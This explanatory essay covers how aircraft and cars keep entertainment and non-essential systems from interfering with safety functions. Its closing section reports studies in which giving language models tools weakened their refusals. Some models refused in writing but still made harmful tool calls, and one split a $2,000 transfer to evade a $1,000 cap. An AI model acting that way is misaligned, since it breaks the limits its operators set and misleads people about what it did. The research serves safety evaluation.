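Investigators found that copper in one of the entertainment system's power cables had melted and hardened again in the area where the fire most likely started. An electric arc, a discharge between a damaged wire and another conductor, had melted it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that this arc was probably associated with the start of the fire, but could not determine whether it came first.

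Gerden, the lead investigator, said in *Swissair 111*, an article from the airline pilots' union ALPA, that at least one wire besides the entertainment cable was probably involved. The board could not find that wire, which could have belonged to either the aircraft or the entertainment system.

The aircraft's circuit breakers and insulation made an arc more dangerous. Circuit breakers of the time tripped when a sustained excess current heated them, so a brief or intermittent arc could fail to trip them. The insulation blankets near the arc had a metallised plastic cover that had passed the required flammability test but could still catch fire and spread it. The board concluded that this cover was probably the first thing to burn, and put inadequate flammability standards at the top of its list of causes. It ruled out overheating in the entertainment system's power supplies because they were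 too far back in the aircraft and showed no fire damage.

The board separately found no link between how the system was connected to aircraft power and the start or spread of the fire. A cable on the same route but fed from the cabin buses would also have been live when the arcing began, because the pilots did not turn the CABIN BUS switch off until 13 minutes and 7 seconds after they first noticed a smell. The fire was already burning by then, and the aircraft hit the water seven and a half minutes later.

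The evidence links Swissair 111's entertainment system to the fire through a cable that ran close to other wiring and flammable material. Even that link is uncertain, because another aircraft wire might have arced first. Connecting the system to the wrong bus was a real hazard on Swissair's MD-11s, but investigators could not establish that it made a difference on this flight, so it would be wrong to cite the crash as one caused by that connection.

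### Why "non-essential" is a poor guide to safety

Santa Barbara Aerospace was right that an MD-11 could fly and land without showing films. But classifying a system by its purpose covers only what the aircraft loses when the system stops working, not what the system may do to its surroundings while it has power or whether the crew can cut that power. To answer those questions, an engineer has to find out where the system gets its electricity, where its cables run, what else is nearby, and which emergency procedures assume that it is off.

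The entertainment system had several such connections. The small breaker that controlled it drew current from the supply side of the breaker for the slats, movable surfaces on the wings that help an aircraft fly slowly. On the two aircraft with screens at every seat, the equipment gave off enough heat to make the cabin hard to cool in warm weather, and pilots had instructions to shut it down if other measures failed. Neither connection played any part in the accident, but both let optional equipment affect the rest of the aircraft.

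Since 1988, the FAA's guidance had called for failure analysis of every system, including non-essential ones. The safety board still found the underlying rule too weak to ensure that all systems, "regardless of their intended use", were compatible with the aircraft's approved design. After the crash, the FAA examined the installation. According to FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash*, the agency found that the installers had not considered the MD-11's electrical design concept, and it banned the system.

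Tesla's memory chip was an ordinary storage part in a unit named for media, and Tesla defended its lifespan by the standards of such parts. But the reversing camera and the defogging controls depended on the chip, so its failure was far more serious than the loss of a music player. Logging and streaming had no safety purpose, yet every write they made used up some of the chip's life.

A designer who started from these connections could have set a daily limit on wear and given each feature a share of it. For the chip to last 12 years, all the software together could use at most 3,000 / (12 × 365) ≈ 0.68 cycles a day, or about 5.5 gigabytes of writes. Guaranteed shares of memory and processor time, which aircraft computers use to keep functions apart, would not be enough on their own, because a program can stay within a small area of storage and still wear it out by rewriting it all day.

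## How aircraft computers keep functions apart

Aircraft makers used to keep functions apart by giving each one its own computer. The autopilot, flight management system and cockpit displays ran on separate machines that exchanged little except sensor readings and control data, so a software fault in one had few ways to spread to the others. Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics, and separate them with partitions. A partition is a part of a computer system with its own memory and processor time, so that faults in other parts cannot reach it.

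### Why aircraft makers began to share computers

Separate computers are expensive because each one adds weight, draws power, needs cooling and maintenance, and often has backup copies. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the FAA and NASA, reported that the major functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors. One faulty processor could still prevent take-off, because the spare capacity elsewhere belonged to other functions. The Boeing 777 was an early success for sharing computers between functions, according to Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*.

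Separate computers did not prevent every feature interaction either. The autothrottle controlled engine thrust and the autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch, but changing thrust affects pitch and vice versa. The two functions therefore kept disturbing each other, especially in turbulence. Rushby saw shared computers as the best hope of coordinating such functions properly.

When programs share a computer, a faulty one may take up too much processor time, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to equipment it isn't meant to control. Rushby gives the example of the Clementine spacecraft, in which a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line with nothing to check it. A device on the line read the garbage as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit, and the spacecraft was lost.

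Partitions also make certification cheaper. Aviation software is graded by how much harm its failure could do, and the strictest grade, Level A, applies where a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe. Without partitions, an optional program on the autopilot's computer would need Level A development too, because its faults could reach the autopilot. The expense discourages engineers from adding useful extras, such as continuous self-tests or information messages for the pilot. With partitions, each program needs only the grade its own function requires. The software that maintains the partitions must meet the grade of the most critical program on the computer.

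### Memory, time and messages under ARINC 653

ARINC 653 is an industry standard for operating systems that run several avionics programs on one computer. It gives each program a partition with its own region of memory. On most processors, a hardware component called the memory management unit checks every read and write against limits set by the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a program tries to exceed those limits, the kernel takes control.

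The kernel also runs the partitions in a fixed sequence, which repeats after a period called the major frame. Engineers specify each partition's place in the sequence with three numbers, as explained by Lukić, Friedrich and Durak, in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics*. The duration is the length of its time window, the period is how often the window recurs, and the offset is how far into the frame the first window starts. A major frame of 100 milliseconds might look like this:

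| Partition | Grade | Duration | Period | Offset | Windows in each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | A | 20 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms | 0–20 and 50–70 ms |
| Flight management | C | 25 ms | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20–45 ms |
| Maintenance log | D | 20 ms | 100 ms | 70 ms | 70–90 ms |

The three partitions use 85 milliseconds and leave 15 spare. Suppose the maintenance log usually finishes in 15 milliseconds but one day has so much to record that it needs 35. At 90 milliseconds a timer returns control to the kernel, which suspends the log with 15 milliseconds of work left. Flight control starts on time at 100 milliseconds. The log resumes in its next window, at 170 milliseconds, and finishes at 185.

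If nothing enforced the limit, the log would run until the 105-millisecond mark and delay flight control by 5 milliseconds. If the log got stuck in an endless loop, flight control would never run again.

The operating system's health monitor then responds to the overrun. According to Krodel and Romanski, it can ignore the fault, restart one process, restart the partition or reset the whole system. Engineers choose the response in advance and store it in a table. A poor choice can undo the partition's protection. If engineers chose a full reset for a logging fault, a late log entry would interrupt flight control.

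If the logging program runs out of time and is suspended while writing to a shared disk, it may leave the disk locked or its files inconsistent. Rushby therefore recommends against letting partitions share such devices directly. A separate partition should own the disk and handle requests from the others, without letting one client's behaviour affect the service another receives.

Partitions exchange messages through ports, which engineers declare in advance. Each channel between ports runs in one direction, and programs cannot change its sender or receiver during operation. A sampling port keeps only the latest value, which suits sensor readings. A queuing port stores messages in order and loses none unless the queue is full.

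A program that needs a reply from another partition should leave its request in a buffer, carry on, and check for the reply later. Suppose flight control sent the log a request 10 milliseconds into the frame and stopped to wait. The log could not read the request until 70 milliseconds, and flight control could not read the reply until 100, so it would waste its whole second window. Programs also need a way to keep working if no reply comes.

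A fixed schedule is predictable but wasteful. If the log finishes after 5 milliseconds, flight control can't use the other 15. Rushby considers a more flexible alternative, in which the kernel runs the most urgent task first and caps the total time each partition can use. A faulty partition could still disrupt the others by using its time in many short bursts, because the processor loses time at every switch. The kernel can count that lost time against the partition that caused it. But a flexible schedule makes it harder to guarantee that every task runs at the right moment, which matters when the task reads a sensor or moves a control surface.

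### What it means for partitions not to interfere

Rushby's "gold standard" for partitioning requires a shared computer to contain faults as effectively as an ideal system with a separate processor for each partition and a dedicated line for each permitted message. His simpler version is that software in one partition must not affect how software in another behaves or performs. This lets engineers test a program with the other partitions empty and expect it to run identically when they are full. But the simpler version is too strict for programs that are supposed to influence each other, as when flight management sends a route to the autopilot. For these, the rule must allow the effects of intended messages and exclude all other effects.

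Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA, turns this aim into mathematics, borrowing from computer security the idea of non-interference. Let C be the list of commands that the shared computer executes, in order, and D(C) the list of results they produce. Let P be an operation that keeps only the entries belonging to one program, a. The partitions work if, for every program a,

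P(D(C), a) = D(P(C, a))

The left side runs all the programs together and then picks out program a's results. The right side runs only program a's commands. If the two sides differ, another program has changed what program a computed.

Di Vito illustrates the equation with two small programs. The first reads 7 from a sensor, adds 1, stores the answer in memory and sends it to an actuator. The second does the same with a reading of 12. By mistake, both store their answers at memory location 1001. If the first program finishes before the second starts, the actuators correctly receive 8 and 13, so a test that used only this order would miss the fault. If the second program runs after the first has stored 8 but before it has sent it, the 8 is overwritten with 13 and both actuators receive 13. The first program's results are then 7, 8 and 13, instead of the 7, 8 and 8 it would produce alone.

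Di Vito used PVS, a program that checks proofs, to prove that three designs keep programs apart as long as every command obeys the rules on which memory its program may use. The simplest design has a fixed set of programs, with permanently assigned memory and no messages between them. In another, the programs take turns using the processor's registers (small stores inside the processor), and the kernel saves and restores the registers' contents at each switch.

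The remaining design lets programs send each other messages, but only through the kernel. This design needs a modified equation, because a program running entirely alone would never receive its messages. The comparison therefore gives each program separate memory but keeps one shared record of the messages.

These proofs show that the access rules are sufficient, but not that any particular kernel enforces them. They cover memory but not timing, so a program that always computed the right answer too late would still pass. Di Vito treated register switching and message passing in separate designs, but real avionics computers do both. No proof of this kind rules out a wrong value sent through a permitted channel. The partitions can work as intended and still let flight management send the autopilot a bad route.

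Partitions cannot protect programs if the computer they share fails. Krodel and Romanski describe an air traffic control system and a flight management system that could stand in for each other in an emergency. If both run on the same computer and it fails, the crew loses both. Engineers still have to put such functions on separate hardware.

### Why meeting ARINC 653 is not enough

Three documents govern different parts of this work. ARINC 653 describes the services that an operating system provides to programs, including partitions, schedules and ports. DO-178C sets out how rigorously developers must build and check software at each grade. DO-297 gives guidance on certifying the shared system as a whole.

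DO-297 filled a gap in the software guidance. Krodel and Romanski found that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, suited a single box with one main function. Its only development objective for integration was to load the code into the target hardware. A shared computer needs much more coordination because different companies may supply its hardware, operating system and programs. DO-297 sets out the role of each company and of the integrator who combines their work. It also supports approval in stages. If the partitions are robust, some of the tests a supplier runs on its own program can count towards approval of the full system.

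An operating system may offer every ARINC 653 service and still have weak partitions, because the standard leaves the implementation open. In *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) point out that the standard doesn't specify how to verify that partitions are isolated in memory, or how long a memory access may take. Many operating systems build their memory maps when the computer starts, and some rebuild them while programs run. This makes the maps harder to verify and can slow memory access.

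Cheptsov and Khoroshilov instead compute the whole memory map before the software is installed, so the kernel only has to load a finished list of settings. The list can be stored in read-only memory, where a fault cannot corrupt it. However, some memory layouts won't fit the hardware. One low-end processor has room for only 16 entries at a time, and the code and data of the kernel and one program take up at least four, leaving at most 12 for everything else.

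Configuration mistakes are another risk. A table can follow the standard's format and still assign one memory location to two programs, which would produce Di Vito's fault. Krodel and Romanski recommend assessing a kernel as if some partition contained code written to break out. Engineers then list the ways the code might succeed, break each one down into specific faults, and trace every fault to a requirement they can test.

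### Where partitions leak

Functions can still interfere with each other despite the memory limits and the schedule, for example through interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current work to handle something else, such as a button press. If an interrupt meant for the maintenance log arrives during flight control's window, the kernel may spend a moment recording it for later, which takes that time away from flight control.

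Suppose recording each signal takes 10 microseconds. A hundred signals in a 20-millisecond window would take 1 millisecond from flight control, which engineers could allow for. But a faulty device that sent a thousand would use up half the window. Rushby's solution is to block these signals until the partition they are meant for is running, or to have each program check its own devices instead.

One partition can also interfere with another through direct memory access, which lets a device such as a disk move large amounts of data to or from memory without involving the processor. On some computers these transfers bypass the memory management unit, so a program with no access to another partition's memory could instruct a disk to write there. Designers can prevent this by physically restricting the addresses the device can reach. A permitted transfer can still slow the current program by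 competing with it for memory, so Rushby would allow only transfers that the current partition has started.

One function can slow another through a shared cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used information. When flight control's window begins, the cache may still be full of the maintenance log's data, and flight control runs slowly until it has loaded its own. Its results are correct but arrive later. Engineers can empty the cache at every switch, turn it off or allow a safety margin, but all of these slow the system. The margin may have to be large, since Rushby notes that features such as caches often make a program's worst-case time twice its average.

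### Processors with several cores

Modern processors contain several cores, each of which can run a program. The schedule on a single core ensures that flight control and the maintenance log never run at the same time, but on two cores they can run simultaneously and may compete for the same cache and path to memory. Engineers call these shared parts interference channels. Emptying the cache when flight control starts no longer solves the problem, because the other core can immediately start refilling it.

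If flight control needs 12 milliseconds of its 20-millisecond window when it runs alone, it can slow down by a factor of 1.67 and still finish on time. In 2019, Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun of the University of Kansas slowed a program by a factor of more than 300 by running hostile programs on the other cores of a common embedded processor. Dividing the cache between the cores did not prevent it. The processor was not an avionics computer, and the hostile programs were designed to do as much harm as possible, so the figure does not indicate how much normal flight software would slow down. But the experiment shows that a program can miss its deadlines even when it has a core and a share of the cache to itself.

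ARINC 653, DO-178C and DO-297 date from when designers had single-core processors in mind, according to Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools. Regulators have since added guidance for multicore processors. This guidance extends robust partitioning so that no partition may use more than its share of time on its own cores, whatever is happening on the others.

Under the FAA's current guidance, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), applicants have to identify the interference channels that could affect their software and verify that their methods of limiting the interference work. If they can show robust partitioning of time and other resources, they may test programs and measure their worst-case execution times separately. Otherwise, they must test and measure them with all the software running together, which removes much of the benefit of developing programs independently.

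EASA, the European regulator, issued matching guidance two years earlier in *Use of multi-core processors* (2022). Neither document is binding. With EASA's approval, a manufacturer in Europe may use another method that meets the underlying requirements and provides equivalent safety.

### Shared networks and passenger entertainment

Computers on an aircraft also share data networks, and a faulty computer that transmits constantly can stop all the others from communicating. One remedy is a guardian, a separate component that lets a computer transmit only at its scheduled times. The guardian needs its own clock and its own copy of the schedule, because otherwise a fault in the computer could affect the guardian too. If computers instead send messages in response to events, a guardian cannot easily distinguish a legitimate burst of messages from a fault, and a simple guardian can only limit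 the rate.

Passenger networks are a harder case because passengers may connect devices that the aircraft maker has never tested, and some passengers may be hostile. When an aircraft has a new feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA can impose extra requirements called special conditions. It did so for the Boeing 787 in January 2008 because the design gave passengers new kinds of connection to data networks that earlier aircraft had kept isolated. Boeing had to ensure that nothing on the passenger network could accidentally or deliberately alter or harm the systems used for flight control or airline operations.

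This requirement still allows some connections. For example, a moving map at a passenger's seat can get the aircraft's position through a link that carries data only towards the passenger network. Such a link protects the flight systems' data but does not address shared wiring or electrical power, which were the hazards on Swissair 111.

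## How cars separate entertainment from safety functions

Cars are moving to shared computers, as aircraft did. According to *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), new vehicles typically run safety functions on a specialised operating system and entertainment on Linux or Android. The two systems may run on separate hardware or share one machine. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, sets the conditions for sharing.

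### Grades from A to D

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the function must be developed, from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

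Adding the three numbers gives the same answer as the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Sudden loss of braking at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and C3, so it is rated ASIL D. A fault that could cause only light injuries (S1) in an everyday situation (E4) that most drivers could handle (C2) is rated ASIL A. If engineers decide that almost any driver could handle it (C1), the total drops to 6 and the function needs no ASIL. It then falls under QM (quality management), the company's ordinary development process.

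Designs can differ on which functions they treat as safety-critical. *Mixed criticality concepts and design*, CentOS's document on Red Hat's operating system for cars, lists the rear-view camera among critical functions, while Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* describes a design in which the camera is QM (not safety-critical). The CentOS document places climate control under QM, although NHTSA counted the loss of defogging among the safety problems in Tesla's touchscreen recall.

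### When different grades may share a system

By default, everything that shares a system must meet the highest safety grade present. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that publishes a common software architecture for cars, explains in its *Overview of Functional Safety Measures* that developers may keep the lower grades if they can show freedom from interference. This means that no failure can spread from one element to another and break a safety requirement.

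As with aircraft software, the default would make optional features very expensive. A film player on the same computer as an ASIL D braking function would have to be developed to ASIL D, and so would the operating system under it. Schneider and Nett wrote in *Safety Issues of Integrating IVI and ADAS functionality* in the mid-2010s that no version of Linux met even ASIL A. That has begun to change, and *Monitoring Vulnerabilities* lists Red Hat's Linux-based system among the platforms for safety functions.

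Schneider and Nett also found a gap in the definition. The standard covers cascading failures, in which one element fails and causes another to fail. If Linux does everything required of it but also writes into memory that belongs to a safety function, it has not failed, so on a strict reading the two are still free from interference. Schneider and Nett therefore recommend a stronger meaning that also rules out errors spread by an element that is still working. The 2018 definition, like the earlier one, requires the first element to fail, so a strict reading would not count Tesla's Boombox as interference either, because it worked as designed.

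### Three kinds of interference

The standard groups its examples of interference under timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information.

When one program runs too long, another can miss its deadline and appear to be at fault. Suppose a camera program needs 4 milliseconds of processor time in every 10. A logging program with higher priority should take 2 milliseconds but takes 7, so the camera program finishes at 11 milliseconds, 1 millisecond late. A monitor that only checks deadlines would report a fault in the camera program. AUTOSAR's operating system gives each task an execution budget, so it would detect the logging program's overrun as soon as that program passed 2 milliseconds. The operating system also limits how long a task may hold a shared resource and how often it may start.

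A second check is the watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software resets it regularly. AUTOSAR's watchdog software tracks whether programs reach set checkpoints often enough and in the right order, and it can let the timer run out if they don't. One of its checks measures the time between two checkpoints, but only when the program reaches the second, so it misses a program that hangs between them. Engineers therefore need to combine it with another check. A restart also interrupts the safety function until the computer is running again.

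Memory interference occurs when one program overwrites another's data. For example, a media player might write a long song title past the end of its own storage and overwrite the measured distance to the car in front. A memory protection unit, a hardware component that checks each memory access, blocks the write and alerts the operating system. The unit does not protect programs in the same partition from each other, so AUTOSAR advises against putting programs with different safety grades in one partition. On some chips, the unit checks only accesses from its own core, so other cores and devices with direct memory access can bypass it.

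Faults can also disrupt the exchange of information. For example, a faulty network component might keep repeating an old message that gives the car's speed as 30 km/h when the car is now travelling at 90 km/h. AUTOSAR's countermeasure is end-to-end protection, in which the sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message. The checksum is a short number calculated from the data, the counter and an identifier that the sender and receiver both know. The receiver can reject the repeated message because its counter has not advanced. A corrupted message fails the checksum, and a message meant for another receiver usually fails it too.

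A misdirected message can still pass the check. One of AUTOSAR's formats has 65,536 possible identifiers but only 256 possible checksums, so many identifiers produce the same checksum. Engineers can use only identifiers that don't share a checksum, or use a newer format with a 32-bit checksum. Neither helps if the sender calculated the wrong speed, because the checksum will match the wrong value.

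Chris Hobbs, a developer at the operating-system company QNX, concluded in the *Electronic Design* article "Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems" that no single form of isolation is enough. AUTOSAR warns that developers can use all its safety mechanisms and still build an unsafe system.

### Dependent failure analysis

To show freedom from interference, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They examine how a failure in one part of a design could reach another, or how a single event could disable both. Analog Devices gives the example of a chip that carries video from two cameras. The forward camera supports braking and steering decisions and has an ASIL, while the rear camera is for parking and is QM.

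If a short circuit in the rear camera's channel pulls down a power supply that both channels use, the forward camera fails too, which is a cascading failure. If the power supply breaks and both cameras fail, engineers call it a common cause failure. Freedom from interference covers only cascading failures, so both cameras can still fail at once on a chip that achieves it. A function that needs a backup also has to be protected against common cause failures.

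Analog Devices describes three ways to deal with cascades. The most effective and expensive is to separate the channels physically and give each its own power supply, clock and memory. The second is to have the chip detect a fault in the rear channel and switch that channel off, provided its circuits have diagnostics good enough for an ASIL. The third is to let the fault happen, detect its effects on the forward camera's data with end-to-end checks, and then move the car to a safe state. This protects the occupants from acting on bad video, but they still lose the function.

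### Films and lane-keeping on one chip

A car might use a chip with four processor cores. One runs a lane-keeping function graded ASIL B, and the other three run Android with films, games and maps, all graded QM. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, gives each side its own operating system and region of memory.

| Fault | What stops or reveals it | What can still get through |
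|---|---|---|
| Android crashes | The hypervisor confines the crash to Android's virtual machine | Loss of any data that lane-keeping expected from Android |
| A game writes to lane-keeping's memory | Memory protection blocks the write | Writes made by a device that the protection does not cover |
| Lane-keeping hangs or runs late | The watchdog notices and can restart it | Delays too short to trip the watchdog |
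| A speed message arrives damaged or twice | The checksum or counter reveals it | A wrong speed with a correct checksum |
| A film uses most of the shared memory's capacity to transfer data | None of these prevents it | Slower lane-keeping |

If lane-keeping has its own core, Android can't take processor time from it. If they share a core, the hypervisor has to divide the time between them. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of ten scheduling methods in four hypervisors. None has a setting for how critical a virtual machine is, so engineers must express this through priorities, time budgets or partitions. Only two of the methods check that the processor can supply the time promised to the virtual machines, and one of those checks exists only in a development version. An engineer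 who promised lane-keeping 6 milliseconds in every 10 and Android another 5 might get no warning.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix, because the cores share a cache and a path to main memory. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a four-core board. One virtual machine ran a set of automotive test programs on one core, while a second used the other three cores to write to memory continuously. The hypervisor kept their memory separate, but one test program took up to 2.3 times as long. If lane-keeping needs 15 milliseconds per camera image and a new image arrives every 33, the same slowdown would raise the processing time to 34.5 milliseconds, which is too late. Playing an ordinary film would probably cause less of a slowdown than a program written to cause congestion.

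To prevent the slowdown, Oliveira and colleagues limit how often each core can access memory. The hypervisor counts each core's accesses and pauses any core that reaches its limit until the next period begins. Strict limits on the second virtual machine eliminated the slowdown. The checking itself reduced performance by 14.3% when the period was one microsecond, but by less than 1% at ten microseconds. The limits mostly slow the entertainment side, which has to wait whenever it reaches its limit, even if lane-keeping is idle.

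Engineers can also divide the shared cache so that each virtual machine uses only its own part, though some of the cache may then be wasted. The virtual machines still share other hardware. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) examines interference through the IOMMU, the component that controls which memory a device can reach. The IOMMU is meant to keep virtual machines apart, but they can slow each other down by competing for it.

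Similar problems arise if the game and the lane-keeping display share graphics hardware. Memory protection for the main processor does not automatically separate programs running on a graphics processor. *Guardian* (2024) describes a way to confine each program's graphics memory accesses, which reduces performance by 9% on average. The tests used machine-learning software, so the slowdown in a car may differ. Even with memory confined, a game could keep the graphics processor busy long enough to delay a warning symbol.

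Red Hat's design, as CentOS describes it, doesn't necessarily need a second operating system. Critical programs run directly on Linux, and QM programs run in a restricted area where they can't detect or stop anything outside. If memory runs short, the system can close QM programs and, as a last resort, shut down the whole area, so the driver would lose the music but keep the blind-spot warning.

### What the Trier prototype left unsolved

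Schneider and Nett, of Trier University of Applied Sciences, built an in-car system that ran two operating systems on a dual-core chip without a hypervisor. Linux handled the touchscreen and the internet connection on one core, and an AUTOSAR operating system handled communication with the car on the other. The prototype ran in five electric cars during a field study of charging. It had no safety function of its own, but it was connected to the car's main network and had to avoid disrupting the systems there.

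Messaging between AUTOSAR and Linux was the most successful part. AUTOSAR placed data for Linux in a buffer. If Linux fell behind and the buffer filled up, AUTOSAR dropped the data instead of waiting, so it never missed a deadline because of Linux. Schneider and Nett wrote that safety functions must treat anything from Linux as unreliable.

Memory was less secure. A Linux start-up setting reserved a region for AUTOSAR, but a bug in the Linux kernel, or any program with administrator rights, could still map that region and write to it. The developers also turned off caching for the AUTOSAR core to avoid delays from the shared cache. This made the core much slower, and moving some of its data to a fast 56-kilobyte memory recovered only part of the lost speed.

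Linux could also switch off or redirect AUTOSAR's interrupts. The developers changed the Linux start-up code to prevent it from doing this, but other parts of the kernel could still alter the interrupts later. Both cores also shared an internal connection to other hardware, and the chip could limit only their combined traffic, so heavy use by Linux could delay AUTOSAR.

Memory protection could not solve the problem of heat. The chip could overheat under full load, and Linux was responsible for slowing it down to prevent this. Because both cores had to run at the same speed, Linux also controlled how fast AUTOSAR ran. The developers checked AUTOSAR's deadlines at the lowest speed, which left much of the chip's capacity unused. Even without special privileges, a faulty or malicious program could try to overheat the chip by keeping Linux busy. Schneider and Nett point out that a hypervisor does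 not remove this risk. They recommend giving the safety side control of the clock speed and verifying that the heat management works.

The alternatives all have drawbacks. Separate hardware, the usual solution, makes it harder for the functions to work closely together. Developing all the software to the highest safety grade would mean doing so for the whole Linux kernel. A hypervisor reduces performance somewhat and, like the partitioning software in aircraft, must meet the highest grade of any function it protects. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) still finds significant challenges on AUTOSAR's newer, more flexible platform.

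### The 2015 Jeep recall

The Trier developers relied on standard Linux security but considered it inadequate for a car that combined entertainment with driver assistance. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, working with *Wired* magazine, showed how serious such a weakness could be by taking control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. According to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*, they got in through the entertainment unit's cellular connection and from there reached other systems in the car.

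The entertainment unit needed connections to the outside world for its online services and to the vehicle network for its other features, but the two were not separated well enough. According to a chronology that the manufacturer, FCA US, filed with NHTSA, the unit accepted commands from unauthenticated sources through a communications port left open by mistake. The supplier had known of security weaknesses since tests in January 2014. Improvements reached new cars that July, a year before the recall.

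FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) covers 1,416,903 vehicles. The company released a software update on July 16, 2015, and later mailed it to owners on USB drives. The cellular carrier also blocked the route used for remote attacks, on July 22 according to the recall report or July 23 according to FCA US's *Statement* (2015). After that, an attacker would have had to be within about 30 metres of a vehicle, and only owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot, roughly 3%, were exposed. FCA US knew of no attacks outside research and did not concede that the vehicles had a defect.

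NHTSA then looked at other carmakers that bought entertainment units from Harman, FCA's supplier. Fortune (2016) reports that the agency found the problem only in FCA's vehicles, because the others had a different security architecture. The danger therefore came from how FCA's units were set up and connected, and a carmaker could install a connected entertainment unit without creating it.

The checks described above would not reliably stop such an attack. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who knows the format can calculate a correct one. ISO added references to cybersecurity in the 2018 edition of its standard.

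### AI components and in-car assistants

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO states in Part 9 that the standard does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken. It therefore does not cover some machine learning errors. A neural network may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even though its hardware is sound and its code runs as written.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses both ordinary faults and wrong or inadequate outputs in AI used for safety-related vehicle systems. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data used to train and test it, provide evidence that it is safe enough, and plan how to monitor it after the car is sold. For a pedestrian detector, managing the data would include checking whether the training images cover the conditions in which the car will drive.

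A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. UL Solutions, a safety-certification company, expects it to add guidance on training data and to align with ISO/PAS 8800 (*ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容*, 2024). Omnex (2026), a training company, still lists machine-learning validation among the gaps to fill and gives the second quarter of 2028 as the publication date.

A language-model assistant can stay outside these requirements if it has no safety role and cannot interfere with functions that have one. The simplest way to ensure this is to limit the commands it can send. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, Grok could hold a conversation but not control the car, and drivers still used the older voice commands for that. In December 2025, Tesla let Grok add and change navigation destinations.

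Setting a destination gives much less control over a car than steering or braking, but Tesla's driver-assistance system can follow the navigation route. If Grok misinterprets a request and enters the wrong address, the car may take a turn the driver did not want. Memory protection and message checks would not catch this error, just as they would not catch a bad route sent to an autopilot. The driver would have to notice the mistake, unless the car required confirmation before changing the route.

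## Adding tools or search can weaken a model's refusals

Car and aircraft engineers can put functions in separate partitions, but a language model's context window has no such partitions. Giving a model a tool adds text to that window, and that text can change whether the model refuses a harmful request, even though the request and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same.

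Web search in a chat product is a convenience feature, because the product could answer most questions without it. An agent that moves money needs tools to work, but they can weaken its refusals in the same way.

### The same requests with and without tools

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 400 harmful requests from a published collection of agent tasks into a harmless counterpart, with as few changes as possible. For example, a request to email customers false invoices might become a request to email them their real ones. The team checked every rewrite by hand.

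In the chat format, a model received a standard system prompt and the request. The agent format added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 58% of the harmful requests in the chat format and 3% in the agent format.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across eight open models tested on AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful agent tasks. The researchers introduced the changes in steps. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were present. Once the tools were visible, refusals fell in all eight models, even with an instruction to reply in ordinary prose. This step accounted for 35% to 88% of the final drop, or 23% to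 62% after the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to call tools.

Part of the gap may come from how they counted, since they looked for tool calls in one setting and had another model judge written replies in the other. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting only requests that a model had already refused in chat. Across five models, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it rarely called tools, not because it chose its actions more carefully. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

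A model can also refuse in writing and make the tool call anyway. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open models that had a tool for fetching web pages. Of the calls the models made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal. A safety test that checked only the written reply would have missed those calls. Fetching a page does little damage by itself, but a tool call that makes a payment or deletes a file may be impossible to reverse.

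Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested payments in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. Their rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum. In one example, a model without tools declined to move $2,000, but with a payment tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B did so in none of the plain requests but 76% of the ambiguous ones. A model without tools can't make payments, so the chat setting could reveal only bad advice.

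### The refusal direction

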